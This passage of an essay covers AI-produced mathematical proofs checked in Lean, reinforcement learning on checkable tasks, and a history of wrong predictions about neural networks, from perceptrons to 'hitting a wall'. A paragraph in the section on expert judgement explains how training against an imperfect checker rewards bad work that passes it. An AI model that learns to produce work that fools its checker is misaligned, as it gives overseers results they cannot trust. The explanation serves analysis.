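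New problems usually have no vetted formal statement. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean code therefore gives no assurance that the paper's argument is sound.

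Experts may also accept a result without fully understanding it. In November, five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted its proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, is consistent. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem, but wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said much the same of the Riemann proof in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

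It is hard to call this shallow. A system that had only picked up the phrases of number theory could not produce millions of lines that pass every check. Alpöge did steer Claude towards a promising approach, though, and a deep result can still borrow from others. (Experts told Scientific American that two results OpenAI announced earlier used recent ideas without proper citation.)

### Learning from a checker

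Collins and Thorne attribute much of the models' improvement to the growing written record, but that doesn't easily explain how quickly models improved at mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for models in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 they were solving problems designed only for top experts. Mathematicians can't have written enough in eighteen months to account for that.

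A better explanation is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and software checks each one, by comparing the final answer with a known one, running tests on a program, or checking a Lean proof. Training then makes successful attempts more probable and failed ones less so. In a common version, attempt *y*ᵢ gets a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 or 0, and the training program changes the weights in the direction

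Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) ∇ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*)

where *x* is the problem, *r̄* is the average reward, and ∇ log *p* is the change in the weights that would make that attempt more probable. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success then counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25.

The model's successful attempts become training text that no person wrote. A developer with a set of problems and software to check the solutions can produce more of it without waiting for people to discuss those problems online. The method can also reward poor reasoning if the software checks only the final answer, because an attempt with two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one. Lean avoids this by checking every step of a proof.

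Human writing still matters, because the model has to succeed sometimes before it can improve. If all eight attempts fail, every *r*ᵢ − *r̄* is zero and the weights don't change. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of success per attempt will fail all eight more than 99 per cent of the time. Pretraining on human text makes the model good enough that some attempts succeed. The results also draw on human work. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten said that with "ten Balabans" people would have finished the proof by the 1990s. So reinforcement learning weakens the claim that models improve only when people write more, but it doesn't show that they could have done without what people had already written.

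An experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI credited reinforcement learning and a great deal of computation. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that nobody could hire enough people to grade the long proofs needed for such training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. OpenAI said it had trained a general reasoning model, not one built for the Olympiad, but disclosed little about how.

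### Where only experts can judge

Tao's worry applies more strongly outside mathematics. If an expert needs an hour to judge one historical argument, a million attempts will take about 500 working years. Software can sometimes replace the expert, but even a low error rate can do a lot of damage. Suppose that one attempt in 100 is good, and that the software passes every good attempt and 5 per cent of the bad ones. Of 10,000 attempts, it will pass 100 good ones and 495 bad ones. About five-sixths of the rewards then go to bad work, and that share rises on harder tasks, where good attempts are rarer. Training on these rewards makes the model better at producing bad work that the software passes.

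AI research requires both programming and judging which findings matter. Software can test whether a program runs but not whether a finding is worth having, so training on checkable tasks will probably improve a model's programming sooner than its judgement.

Physicists make a similar distinction about quantum gravity, the unfinished attempt to reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity. Vishnu Jejjala, a theorist at the University of the Witwatersrand, said the Yang–Mills result showed that models can carry out long technical arguments when the target is fixed. For that result, the theory was known, a strategy existed and a computer could check every line. In quantum gravity, somebody first has to choose the right physical principles. Jejjala's colleague Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town added that physicists haven't agreed on what needs proving.

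These are theorists' opinions, not tests of a model. The headline of the Head Topics report that contains them, *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, is stronger than most of their remarks support. Another of the physicists, Kevin Goldstein, expects the world's best mathematicians and theoretical physicists to be machines within five years. He still thinks a theory of quantum gravity is unlikely soon, mainly because experiments can't easily reach the energies needed to test one.

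## Past claims about what neural networks could not do

Since the 1950s, experts have forecast what learning machines would or wouldn't be able to do, and many of their forecasts, both optimistic and pessimistic, were wrong. Some pessimists had a proof, but people remembered it as proving more than it did. Others relied on one well-chosen example or a general argument about how such machines work.

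### Perceptrons, 1969

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. Its input was a grid of points called a retina. Each association unit in the next layer responded to some of these points through fixed connections. An output unit added up the association units' signals, and training changed only the strength of the connections into the output unit. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT worked out what such a machine can and can't compute.

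The simplest thing it can't compute without help is exclusive-or, the rule "one or the other, but not both". A threshold unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold *θ* and 0 if it doesn't. With two inputs, exclusive-or needs four things to be true:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ *θ*.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so *w*₁ > *θ*.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so *w*₂ > *θ*.
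- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*.

Adding the first and last inequalities gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ 2*θ*. Adding the middle two gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*. These contradict each other, so no weights satisfy all four inequalities, and training cannot find any.

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the smallest network that solves the problem, which needs only one extra "hidden" unit. The hidden unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives both inputs with weight 1 and the hidden unit's signal with weight −2. When one input is on, the output unit's total is 1, so it outputs 1. When both are on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it outputs 0. Researchers knew by 1961 that hidden units could do this, but they had no good procedure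 for training them.

Minsky and Papert's theorems were about larger versions of the exclusive-or problem. Computing parity means determining whether the number of active points on the retina is odd, which with two points is the same as exclusive-or. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit receives connections from every point. Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine had 400 points, and each of its association units could receive at most 40 connections.

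Connectedness asks whether the active points form a single figure. Here the number of points that some association unit must see grows without limit as the retina grows, and on a retina of 100 by 100 it is already many hundreds. If each unit sees only a small circle of the retina, the proof takes a few lines. It uses four long figures that differ only at their two ends. Let *a* be the contribution to the total from units that see the left end, *b* the contribution from those that see the right end, and *c* the contribution from the rest, with a positive total meaning "connected". The first figure is in two pieces. Changing either end joins them, and changing both ends separates them again:

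- *a*₀ + *b*₀ + *c* ≤ 0
- *a*₁ + *b*₀ + *c* > 0
- *a*₀ + *b*₁ + *c* > 0
- *a*₁ + *b*₁ + *c* ≤ 0

The sum of the first and last lines can't be positive, while the sum of the middle two must be. But the two sums are equal, so the conditions contradict each other. This is the same contradiction as in exclusive-or, with the inputs now spread across a picture.

These theorems from 1969 still hold, but they don't cover networks with several trained layers. The book discusses such networks in one short passage, without proof. Minsky and Papert mention their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", call it an important problem to confirm or reject this judgement, and allow that somebody might discover a powerful learning theorem for these machines. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review that perceptron researchers saw the simple machine as a "temporary handhold",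 and that its critics had mistaken it for the final structure. He added that people also can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots.

The judgement was wrong. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained hidden layers on exclusive-or, parity and other problems. Their method, back-propagation, replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve. A small change to a weight usually makes no difference to the output of a sharp threshold, so the training program cannot determine which way to move the weight. The smooth curve lets the program calculate how much each weight in each layer contributed to the error.

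In the 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert maintained that little significant had changed. They expected networks trained by backpropagation to fail on larger problems because learning would be too slow or would get stuck in poor solutions. This prediction was more specific than the one they made in 1969, and it proved less accurate. Developers now use the same basic method to train language models with billions of weights.

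### Did the book end the funding?

The dates and interviews in Olazaran suggest that *Perceptrons* did less to cut off money for neural networks than short histories often claim. Funding for the network project at the Stanford Research Institute ran out in 1966, and the group moved to robotics. The engineer Bernard Widrow had also left neural networks for signal processing. Rosenblatt's main source of support was the Office of Naval Research. Marvin Denicoff, an official there, said that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums "well before" the book came out.

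Growth in American science funding also slowed sharply from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's budget for 1970 required research to have direct military relevance. Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell, blamed the amendment for his loss of grants. He recalled grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which is hard to reconcile with the $40,000 or $50,000 that Denicoff gave as the level of his office's funding.

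This evidence doesn't entirely clear Minsky and Papert. Researchers knew many of their arguments by the mid-1960s, so these could have influenced funders before the book appeared. By their own account, Minsky and Papert wrote it partly because they thought money and effort were going into misleading work. Olazaran calls the book the "last push". A sociologist, he also holds that alliances and rhetoric settle scientific disputes, and that technical superiority results from the settlement and so can't explain it. But his own evidence includes a technical reason for the decline: nobody could train a hidden layer well.

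Many readers treated the judgement in *Perceptrons* as if it were part of the theorem. *One AI or Many?*, an essay by Papert on Daily Papert, compares the book to the pig's heart that the huntsman in Snow White presents as proof of her death. People took the book as proof that neural networks were dead, but it did not prove this.

### The box in the pen, 1960

The closest precedent for the complaint about specialist knowledge comes from machine translation. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) discusses how a computer could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy who finds his lost toy box. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and every competent reader picks the enclosure. Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, claimed that "no existing or imaginable program"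 would enable a computer to do the same.

Other researchers thought that a program could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers. They take "pen" to mean an enclosure because they know how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, which the story doesn't mention. A special rule for this sentence would fail on the next example. "Pen" means a writing pen in "The pen was in the inkstand" and an enclosure in "The inkstand was in the pen", although both sentences use the same words.

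His colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would then need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that people's knowledge is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

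Despite its title, the paper doesn't contain a proof. The example shows that the surrounding words are not enough by themselves, but the conclusion about "no imaginable program" assumes that someone would have to write the knowledge down as facts and rules. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and reported that a growing minority, himself included, felt sure that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of qualified human translators. He also mentioned the view that the field had reached an impasse and that only a radical change of approach could free it.

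That change came when researchers trained networks on enormous amounts of text. People write about putting things in boxes, babies in playpens and pens in pockets, and a network that learns to predict such sentences picks up a good deal about what fits into what, without anyone typing in the sizes of boxes and pens. Bar-Hillel's *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the survey to which he attached his argument, included a section against overestimating statistics, but statistical methods turned out to be the more promising route.

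The pen sentence is now a poor test, since sixty years of discussion of it must be in the training text. A better one is the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences that depend on the same kind of knowledge. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a program must decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan and others, 2022), which Marcus co-wrote, reports that systems built on language models had passed 90 per cent accuracy by 2019. The paper accepts that the test has been beaten, but not that the winning systems have common sense.

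Bar-Hillel was therefore wrong about what was possible, though he was right about the following decades. Two of his lesser points have held up better. The first is that partial success misleads people about how much work remains. A program that cuts the possible translations of a 20-word sentence from tens of thousands to about 80 seems to have done most of the work, but choosing among those 80 may take many times the effort. The second is that when a word nearly always has one meaning in a field, a program will use that meaning even in the exceptional case. The resulting sentence reads well but is wrong, so an editor has no chance of noticing the mistake. The models that treated the apocalypse puzzle as the ordinary Monty Hall game made a similar error.

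The case is a precedent only for knowledge that can be inferred from text. Millions of ordinary sentences hold clues to the size of a playpen, but there may be none in print about the position of a capacitor in a laser. A model trained to predict text can't learn what the text doesn't contain in any form.

### Colourless green ideas, 1957

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), the linguist Noam Chomsky compared two strings of words:

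1. Colourless green ideas sleep furiously.
2. Furiously sleep ideas green colourless.

Both are nonsense, but English speakers accept the first as grammatical and reject the second. Chomsky assumed that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English, and concluded that any statistical model would have to rule both out on the same grounds.

Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, points out that Chomsky's argument tacitly assumes a model must give probability zero to anything it hasn't seen. That is true only of a model that copies the observed frequencies exactly. In 1953, four years before Chomsky's book, Good published a method, based on Turing's work, for reserving some probability for unseen events. Kalai and Vempala later used this Good–Turing estimate for facts missing from the training text.

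Pereira then ran the comparison. His model predicts each word from the one before it, by way of 16 hidden classes that it learns from newspaper text without any grammatical labels:

*p*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) = Σ_c *p*(*c* | *w*₁) × *p*(*w*₂ | *c*)

For example, after "green" the model might give a probability of 0.5 to a class of mostly nouns, and "ideas" might have a probability of 0.001 within that class. This class alone would then give "ideas" a probability of 0.0005 after "green", even if the phrase "green ideas" never occurs in the newspapers. The classes also keep the model small. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a full table of word pairs has 100 million entries, while the class model needs about 320,000.

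Pereira's model gave the first string about 200,000 times the probability of the second. Leakage is unlikely to explain this, even if a newspaper had quoted Chomsky, because the model's 16 classes are far too coarse to store a quotation. A very simple model was therefore enough to show that Chomsky was wrong about his own example. The important changes were better statistics and computers that could count words in large collections of text.

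Chomsky's broader claim, that the probability of word strings can't serve as a theory of human grammar, is a separate question. Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, concede that probability can distinguish his sentence from its reversal. By their count, the three-word sequences in the original are jointly about 38 times as probable as those in the reversed string. But they also tested two probability models, a three-word model and a simple recurrent network, on three sets of sentences: examples from a linguistics journal, examples from a textbook, and all 120 orderings of Chomsky's five words. The models accounted for 13 to 31 per cent of the fine differences in how acceptable people found the sentences, which standard grammars don't try to explain. But they failed to capture 12 to 35 per cent of the contrasts that linguists had set up to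 isolate one grammatical property at a time.

Those were weak models even for 2018. *BLiMP* (Warstadt and others, 2020) tested the larger GPT-2 on 67,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80 per cent of the time, and people agreed with the intended answer about 89 per cent of the time. Even a perfect score would not have answered Chomsky's deeper question of what people know when they know a language, because a machine can sort sentences correctly without doing it as people do.

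### Systematic thought, 1988

When back-propagation revived interest in neural networks, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published a long attack on them, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that people who can understand one thought can also understand closely related ones. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". A system that builds thoughts out of reusable parts has this ability automatically, because both thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. They argued that in a neural network, one unit might stand for the first thought and another for the second, and nothing would prevent the network from having one thought without the other.

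Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network without reusable parts can't explain why thought is systematic, and that a network with them is merely the hardware on which a symbolic system runs, as transistors are for a word processor. This is a philosophical argument about explanation, not a theorem, and it never ruled out a network that behaves systematically.

For a long time, experiments supported the practical side of the complaint. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Lake and Baroni trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The training data included "jump" only on its own, along with many longer commands that used other verbs. When tested on longer commands containing "jump", the networks got only about 1 per cent right.

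Five years later the same two researchers reported success in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (2023). They kept a standard network design but trained it on a long series of small invented languages instead of one, each with new meanings for its words. In each language, the network saw a few examples and then had to interpret new combinations. For example, if "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. Memorizing the answers for one language did not help with the next, because the meanings changed. Twenty-five people who tried such a task got about 80 per cent of the answers right. The trained network did about as well and made some of the same mistakes.

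On older tests, the network handled new words in familiar sentence patterns almost perfectly. But it failed every time the sentence had an unfamiliar structure or the answer had to be longer than any in training, whereas a person who understands "and" has no trouble with a longer list.

Supporters of Fodor and Pylyshyn can also object that the researchers put the systematicity into the training, which consisted entirely of languages made of reusable parts. Defenders of the network can reply that children hear such a language too. But Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why thought has to be systematic, and showing that a network can learn to be systematic doesn't show that it must be. The other half of the dilemma is harder to test, because a critic can say that any network that succeeds is really a symbolic system. As with Collins and Thorne's "hypernormal" sciences, testing the claim would require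 some sign, fixed in advance, that distinguishes a network that is really a symbolic system from one that isn't.

Language models provide evidence for both sides. They routinely interpret sentences that nobody has written before. Yet *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund and others, 2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33 per cent of the time. Models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. The failure occurred with facts learned in training, so it may have more to do with how networks store information than with how they combine it.

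### "Hitting a wall", 2022

Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. People on both sides now cite the title as if it were the whole argument. The essay made several separate claims, and they have done very differently:

- **Larger models are more fluent but no more trustworthy.** This was partly right. Models still state falsehoods, and better recall didn't stop Gemini 3 Pro from guessing. But hallucination rates differ so widely between models that developers can evidently do a good deal about them without abandoning neural networks.
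- **Scaling may already be near the point of diminishing returns.** As a forecast of where the field was heading, this failed. As a claim about size alone, it is harder to judge, because recent improvement has come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use.
- **Deep learning by itself struggles even in orderly domains such as arithmetic.** This has aged worst. OpenAI's Olympiad model wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and without tools, and models have since proved theorems that nobody had proved. For exact sums with very long numbers, a calculator is still the better choice.
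- **Networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training examples.** This still holds in a weaker form. The models that Avena and colleagues tested in 2026 did far worse on misleading probability problems than on textbook exercises.
- **The best way forward is a hybrid of networks and symbols.** Both sides can claim this one. Many of the new proofs come from a network that writes in Lean, and Lean is a symbolic system through and through. But the network finds the proof and Lean only checks it, whereas Marcus wanted symbols to do part of the thinking.

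None of these claims came with a proof. Marcus generalized from failures that he and others had observed, and he was usually right about those failures. The main change since then has been training on tasks that software can check, which was a minor part of language modelling when he wrote.

### Promises that failed

In July 1958 the Office of Naval Research held a press event for the perceptron, as Olazaran describes. The New York Times reported that the navy expected a machine "able to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration, a large IBM computer simulating a perceptron learned only to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of a field, and got 97 out of 100 right. The device compared figures only by how far they overlapped on its retina, so it couldn't have told squares from triangles of similar size if the test had mixed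 them.

Rosenblatt later complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But he had made some of the claims himself, including that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that instant speech translation would then be only one difficult step away. Neural networks can now do both, but speech translation took more than half a century, and the networks that did it had many trained layers.

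In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist within three to eight years. Nothing close to it existed by 1978. Minsky denied making the prediction, and Charles Rosen, a researcher whose robot featured in the same article, thought the piece contained some good material and "much rubbish". The quotation is therefore doubtful evidence about Minsky's own judgement. The prediction concerned the symbolic programs then in favour, so the people who had dismissed neural networks had also made overconfident promises about their own approach.

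Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural network training, told an audience in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been talking only about reading images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

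Hinton's defence has some merit. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), Lång and others compared two ways of checking breast scans in a trial with about 80,000 women. In the usual method, two radiologists read each scan, and they found 203 cancers. In the other, a network sorted the scans and most went to a single radiologist. The radiologists using this method found 244 cancers, with 44 per cent less reading work. But radiologists still made the decisions, and they also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and talk to patients. Hinton had judged one task, perhaps correctly, and then drew a conclusion about the whole job, much as Minsky and Papert had extended their conclusion about networks with one layer to networks with many.

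### Limits that still stand

Some old limits still hold. Parity, for instance, is also a problem for the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Hahn (2020), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that one simplified kind of transformer can't compute parity for inputs of every length. For a more realistic kind, he proved that changing a single input has less effect as the input gets longer, whereas for parity a single change always reverses the answer. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, then built a transformer by hand that computes parity correctly at every length, using a standard component that Hahn's analysis had left out. A language model can also write down a running tally ("odd, even, odd") instead of processing the whole input at once. As with the 1969 theorem, Hahn's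 proofs remain correct, but people got around the limits by changing the network or how they used it.

Another lasting limit is that networks need far more data than children do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens. Recent models train on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, about 110,000 times as many. Chomsky and his followers have long argued that children hear too little to learn a language by general methods, so they must be born with a faculty specific to language. The success of language models doesn't refute this, because the models get so much more text.

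Pereira finds a gap in the argument. Any learner with limited data has to favour some hypotheses over others, but that preference need not be specific to language. A general preference for simpler rules might be enough. Nobody has yet settled the question by building a network that learns as much as a child does from what a child hears.

| Claim | Support at the time | Outcome so far | What made the difference |
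|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons with one trained layer and local connections can't compute parity or connectedness (Minsky and Papert, 1969) | Proof | Still true | Networks with trained hidden layers fall outside it |
| Extending perceptrons to many layers would be sterile (same book) | Intuitive judgement | Wrong | Back-propagation and faster computers |
| No imaginable program could interpret "pen" correctly (Bar-Hillel, 1960) | One example and an argument about knowledge | Wrong, after decades of being right in practice | Training on vast amounts of text |
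| Any statistical model must treat both "green ideas" strings alike (Chomsky, 1957) | An assumption about unseen phrases | Wrong for these strings; the wider claim about grammar is in dispute | Reserving probability for unseen phrases |
| Neural networks can't explain systematic thought (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) | Philosophical argument | In dispute | Training on many small languages |
| Deep learning is hitting a wall (Marcus, 2022) | Observed failures | Wrong about orderly domains, partly right about reliability | Training on checkable tasks |
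| Perceptrons would soon recognise people and translate speech (Rosenblatt and the press, 1958) | A left-or-right demonstration | Right about neural networks, but decades late | Many trained layers, more data and computing power |
| Average human intelligence in a machine by 1978 (attributed to Minsky, 1970) | None given | Wrong | Symbolic programs fell far short |
| Networks would outdo radiologists within five or ten years (Hinton, 2016) | Progress in image recognition | Partly right about scans, wrong about the job | The job includes much more than reading scans |

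## What past dismissals are worth for a forecast

People who expect language models to keep improving often argue that today's critics are probably wrong because neural networks have gone on to do many of the things earlier critics said they couldn't. Carlini makes a version of this argument when he writes that researchers have a "poor track record" of predicting what language models could never do. In several cases, he adds, an existing model had already proved the prediction wrong.

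The argument has some force, because an expert's claim that neural networks can't do something deserves doubt if you know nothing else about it. How much doubt depends on how often such claims have failed, and nobody has a full list of them.

### The dismissals people remember

Wrong dismissals make better stories than correct ones, so the dismissals people remember probably overstate how often experts were wrong. Minsky and Papert's verdict on networks with many layers is famous, while hardly anyone retells the correct complaints about methods that went nowhere. If someone can recall 20 occasions when experts said that neural networks would never do something, and the experts were wrong on 15 of them, their true failure rate is probably lower than 75 per cent.

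If people remember 30 per cent of the wrong dismissals and only 10 per cent of the right ones, the 15 wrong ones they recall stand for 50, and the 5 right ones also stand for 50. The true failure rate is then one half. In general, if wrong dismissals are *r* times as likely to be remembered,

true odds of failure = remembered odds ÷ *r*

If *r* is 3, odds of 3 to 1 become even. If *r* is 5, they become 3 to 5, which is a failure rate of 37.5 per cent. Nobody has measured *r*, so the same memories could reflect very different failure rates.

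Claims with the word "never" add a bias in the same direction, because one success refutes them but no number of failures confirms them. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Luu reviews the forecasts of Zitron, a prominent AI critic, but leaves out his claim that progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine about as capable as people at most mental work) will never happen. Nobody could reliably mark that claim correct. If reviewers count only settled claims, they can count an undated dismissal only as a failure.

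The 15 failures also aren't independent pieces of evidence. Training on enormous amounts of text disproved Bar-Hillel's claim about the word "pen" along with many other people's doubts about translation and grammar. When one change disproves ten dismissals, they count as closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

The obvious remedy is to choose whose predictions to check before looking at how they turned out. In an earlier review of optimistic predictions, Luu took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. This stops a reviewer from picking people because they are known to have been wrong, though some futurists may be well known because of a lucky prediction. Nobody seems to have done the same for pessimistic claims about neural networks.

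### Neural networks or this method?

The failure rate also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster counts as similar to the new one. In the invented example, 50 of 100 dismissals were wrong. Suppose that in 30 of those 50 cases, the ability arrived only after researchers changed the method, such as by adding trained layers. Then the claim "neural networks can't do this" was wrong 50 times in 100, but the claim "this method can't do this" was wrong only 20 times.

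The success of hidden layers showed that people who had dismissed neural networks altogether were wrong, and that those who had said one trained layer wasn't enough were right. Most prominent critics of language models are likewise making a claim about a method rather than neural networks in general. A history of networks overcoming limits through new methods therefore doesn't count against these critics, and may even support them.

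A critic could instead list methods whose supporters thought they would lead to general intelligence. Carlini mentions expert systems, which reasoned from hand-written rules and "went nowhere". He also mentions support vector machines, an older method that learns from examples and reached a hard limit in what it could do. Sceptics have a much better record on this list. Language models belong on both lists, and we can't tell from history alone which one is more relevant.

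### The first-step fallacy

People can make the opposite mistake and treat every success as progress towards the final goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Bar-Hillel. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he describes it as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" that leads to AI, so that even a trivial improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon (reprinted in Mind Matters, 2021). In a longer version of the passage, which Mitchell shows on a slide in *Why AI is harder than we think* (2022), Dreyfus adds that researchers ran into an unexpected obstacle, which broke the supposed continuum.

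Dreyfus was right that a series of successes doesn't prove that the same approach will go all the way, but it doesn't follow that the approach will stop short. Climbing a tree gets a person closer to the moon but could never get them there, while early work on small rockets did lead to a moon landing. Telling which kind of progress a method is making requires knowing something about how the method works.

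Dreyfus also made the mistake critics are famous for, doubting that machines could do something they later did. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) makes fun of his argument that a computer-controlled arm couldn't be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Such arms now play against people and sometimes win.

Bergstrom and West apply the fallacy to language models, with a slightly different definition. For them it is the belief that large recent progress makes even greater progress inevitable. Dreyfus was asking whether the steps lead to the goal at all, while they are mainly asking whether the pace will last. They illustrate it with excuses such as "Sure, LLMs can't do math yet, but they will only get better", and then list limits they expect the models to run into. Their examples, which date from around the beginning of 2025, have done unevenly:

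| Example | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Models can't do mathematics | No longer true: models have proved theorems that nobody had proved |
| Models can't write good scientific papers | Failing in mathematics, still unclear in most other fields |
| Models often state falsehoods | Still true, though some models now do so far less than others |
| Rare situations defeat a system with no logical model underneath | Partly true: misleading puzzles still catch models, but so far they have solved several problems whose solutions nobody had written down |
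| Training on machine-written text makes models worse | True of unfiltered text, false of text that software has checked |
| A narrow model will probably beat a general one at any specific task | Doubtful: OpenAI says a general reasoning model produced its Olympiad result |

A sound observation can support a bad forecast, as in the argument about machine-written text. Bergstrom and West compare training a model on its own output to photocopying a page of *The Hobbit*, then copying the copy, until only static is left. A photocopier adds errors and can't remove them. But in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, software catches the failed attempts, so the errors don't build up in the same way.

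Even without a checker, a model can do better than its training text. Carlini cites research in which models trained on weak players' chess games learned to play better than any of those games. A likely reason is that weak players make different mistakes. If 40 per cent of them find the best move in a position and the rest split evenly among six other moves, a model that plays the most common move will play the best one.

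They also asked Google in January 2025 what $50 an hour comes to in a year. The AI-generated summary relied on dubious figures from a jobs website and gave an average of $67,254, although 40 hours a week for 52 weeks comes to $104,000. That is a fair complaint about one product's choice of sources but weak evidence of what the underlying architecture can do.

So people who said in early 2025 that models would get better at mathematics were right, even if their only evidence was recent progress. The lesson opens with a bolder forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI systems will be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The deadline for that forecast is the end of 2027, which has not yet passed.

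### Evidence about the fault itself

The record of past dismissals is most useful before anyone has studied the fault in question. After that, direct evidence should count for more. A short calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Start with a 30 per cent chance that some fault is lasting, meaning that the present method can't remove it. Then models and their training data grow a great deal. If the fault is lasting, there is a 90 per cent chance that it persists at about the same level and a 10 per cent chance that it shrinks steadily, perhaps because the test is a poor measure of it. If it isn't lasting, there is a 30 per cent chance that it persists anyway and a 70 per cent chance that it shrinks. By Bayes' rule, if the fault persists,

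*P*(lasting) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 56 per cent

If it shrinks, the result is 0.03 / 0.52, or about 6 per cent. A forecaster who reads the history differently might start at 50 per cent:

| Starting estimate | If the fault persists | If the fault shrinks steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | 6% |
| 50% | 75% | 12.5% |

The two forecasters' estimates differ by 20 points at the start and by 19 if the fault persists. But the first forecaster's estimate differs by 50 points depending on whether the fault persists or shrinks, and the second's differs by more than 62. Testing successive models is therefore a better way to learn whether, say, misleading puzzles will always defeat language models than studying the perceptron.

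A fault's persistence is strong evidence that it is lasting only if developers were trying to remove it, or if growth alone should have removed it. For example, most benchmarks reward guessing, so models might keep guessing even if the method could stop it. If a fault that isn't lasting would persist 80 per cent of the time for such reasons, its persistence raises the estimated probability that it is lasting only from 30 to about 33 per cent. A fault can also shrink for a while and then level off, so a few years of improvement don't show that it will disappear.

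### How the forecasters have done

Reviewers have scored the forecasts of several people, including Ed Zitron, a writer who argues that the AI industry is a bubble. Zitron is the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu has come across, and Luu found nearly all of Zitron's settled predictions wrong. People often quote his forecasts about companies and technology together, but only those about technology bear on what models can do.

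His business forecasts included these:

- In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company". Its revenue grew by 22 per cent in 2025 and by 30 per cent in the first half of 2026.
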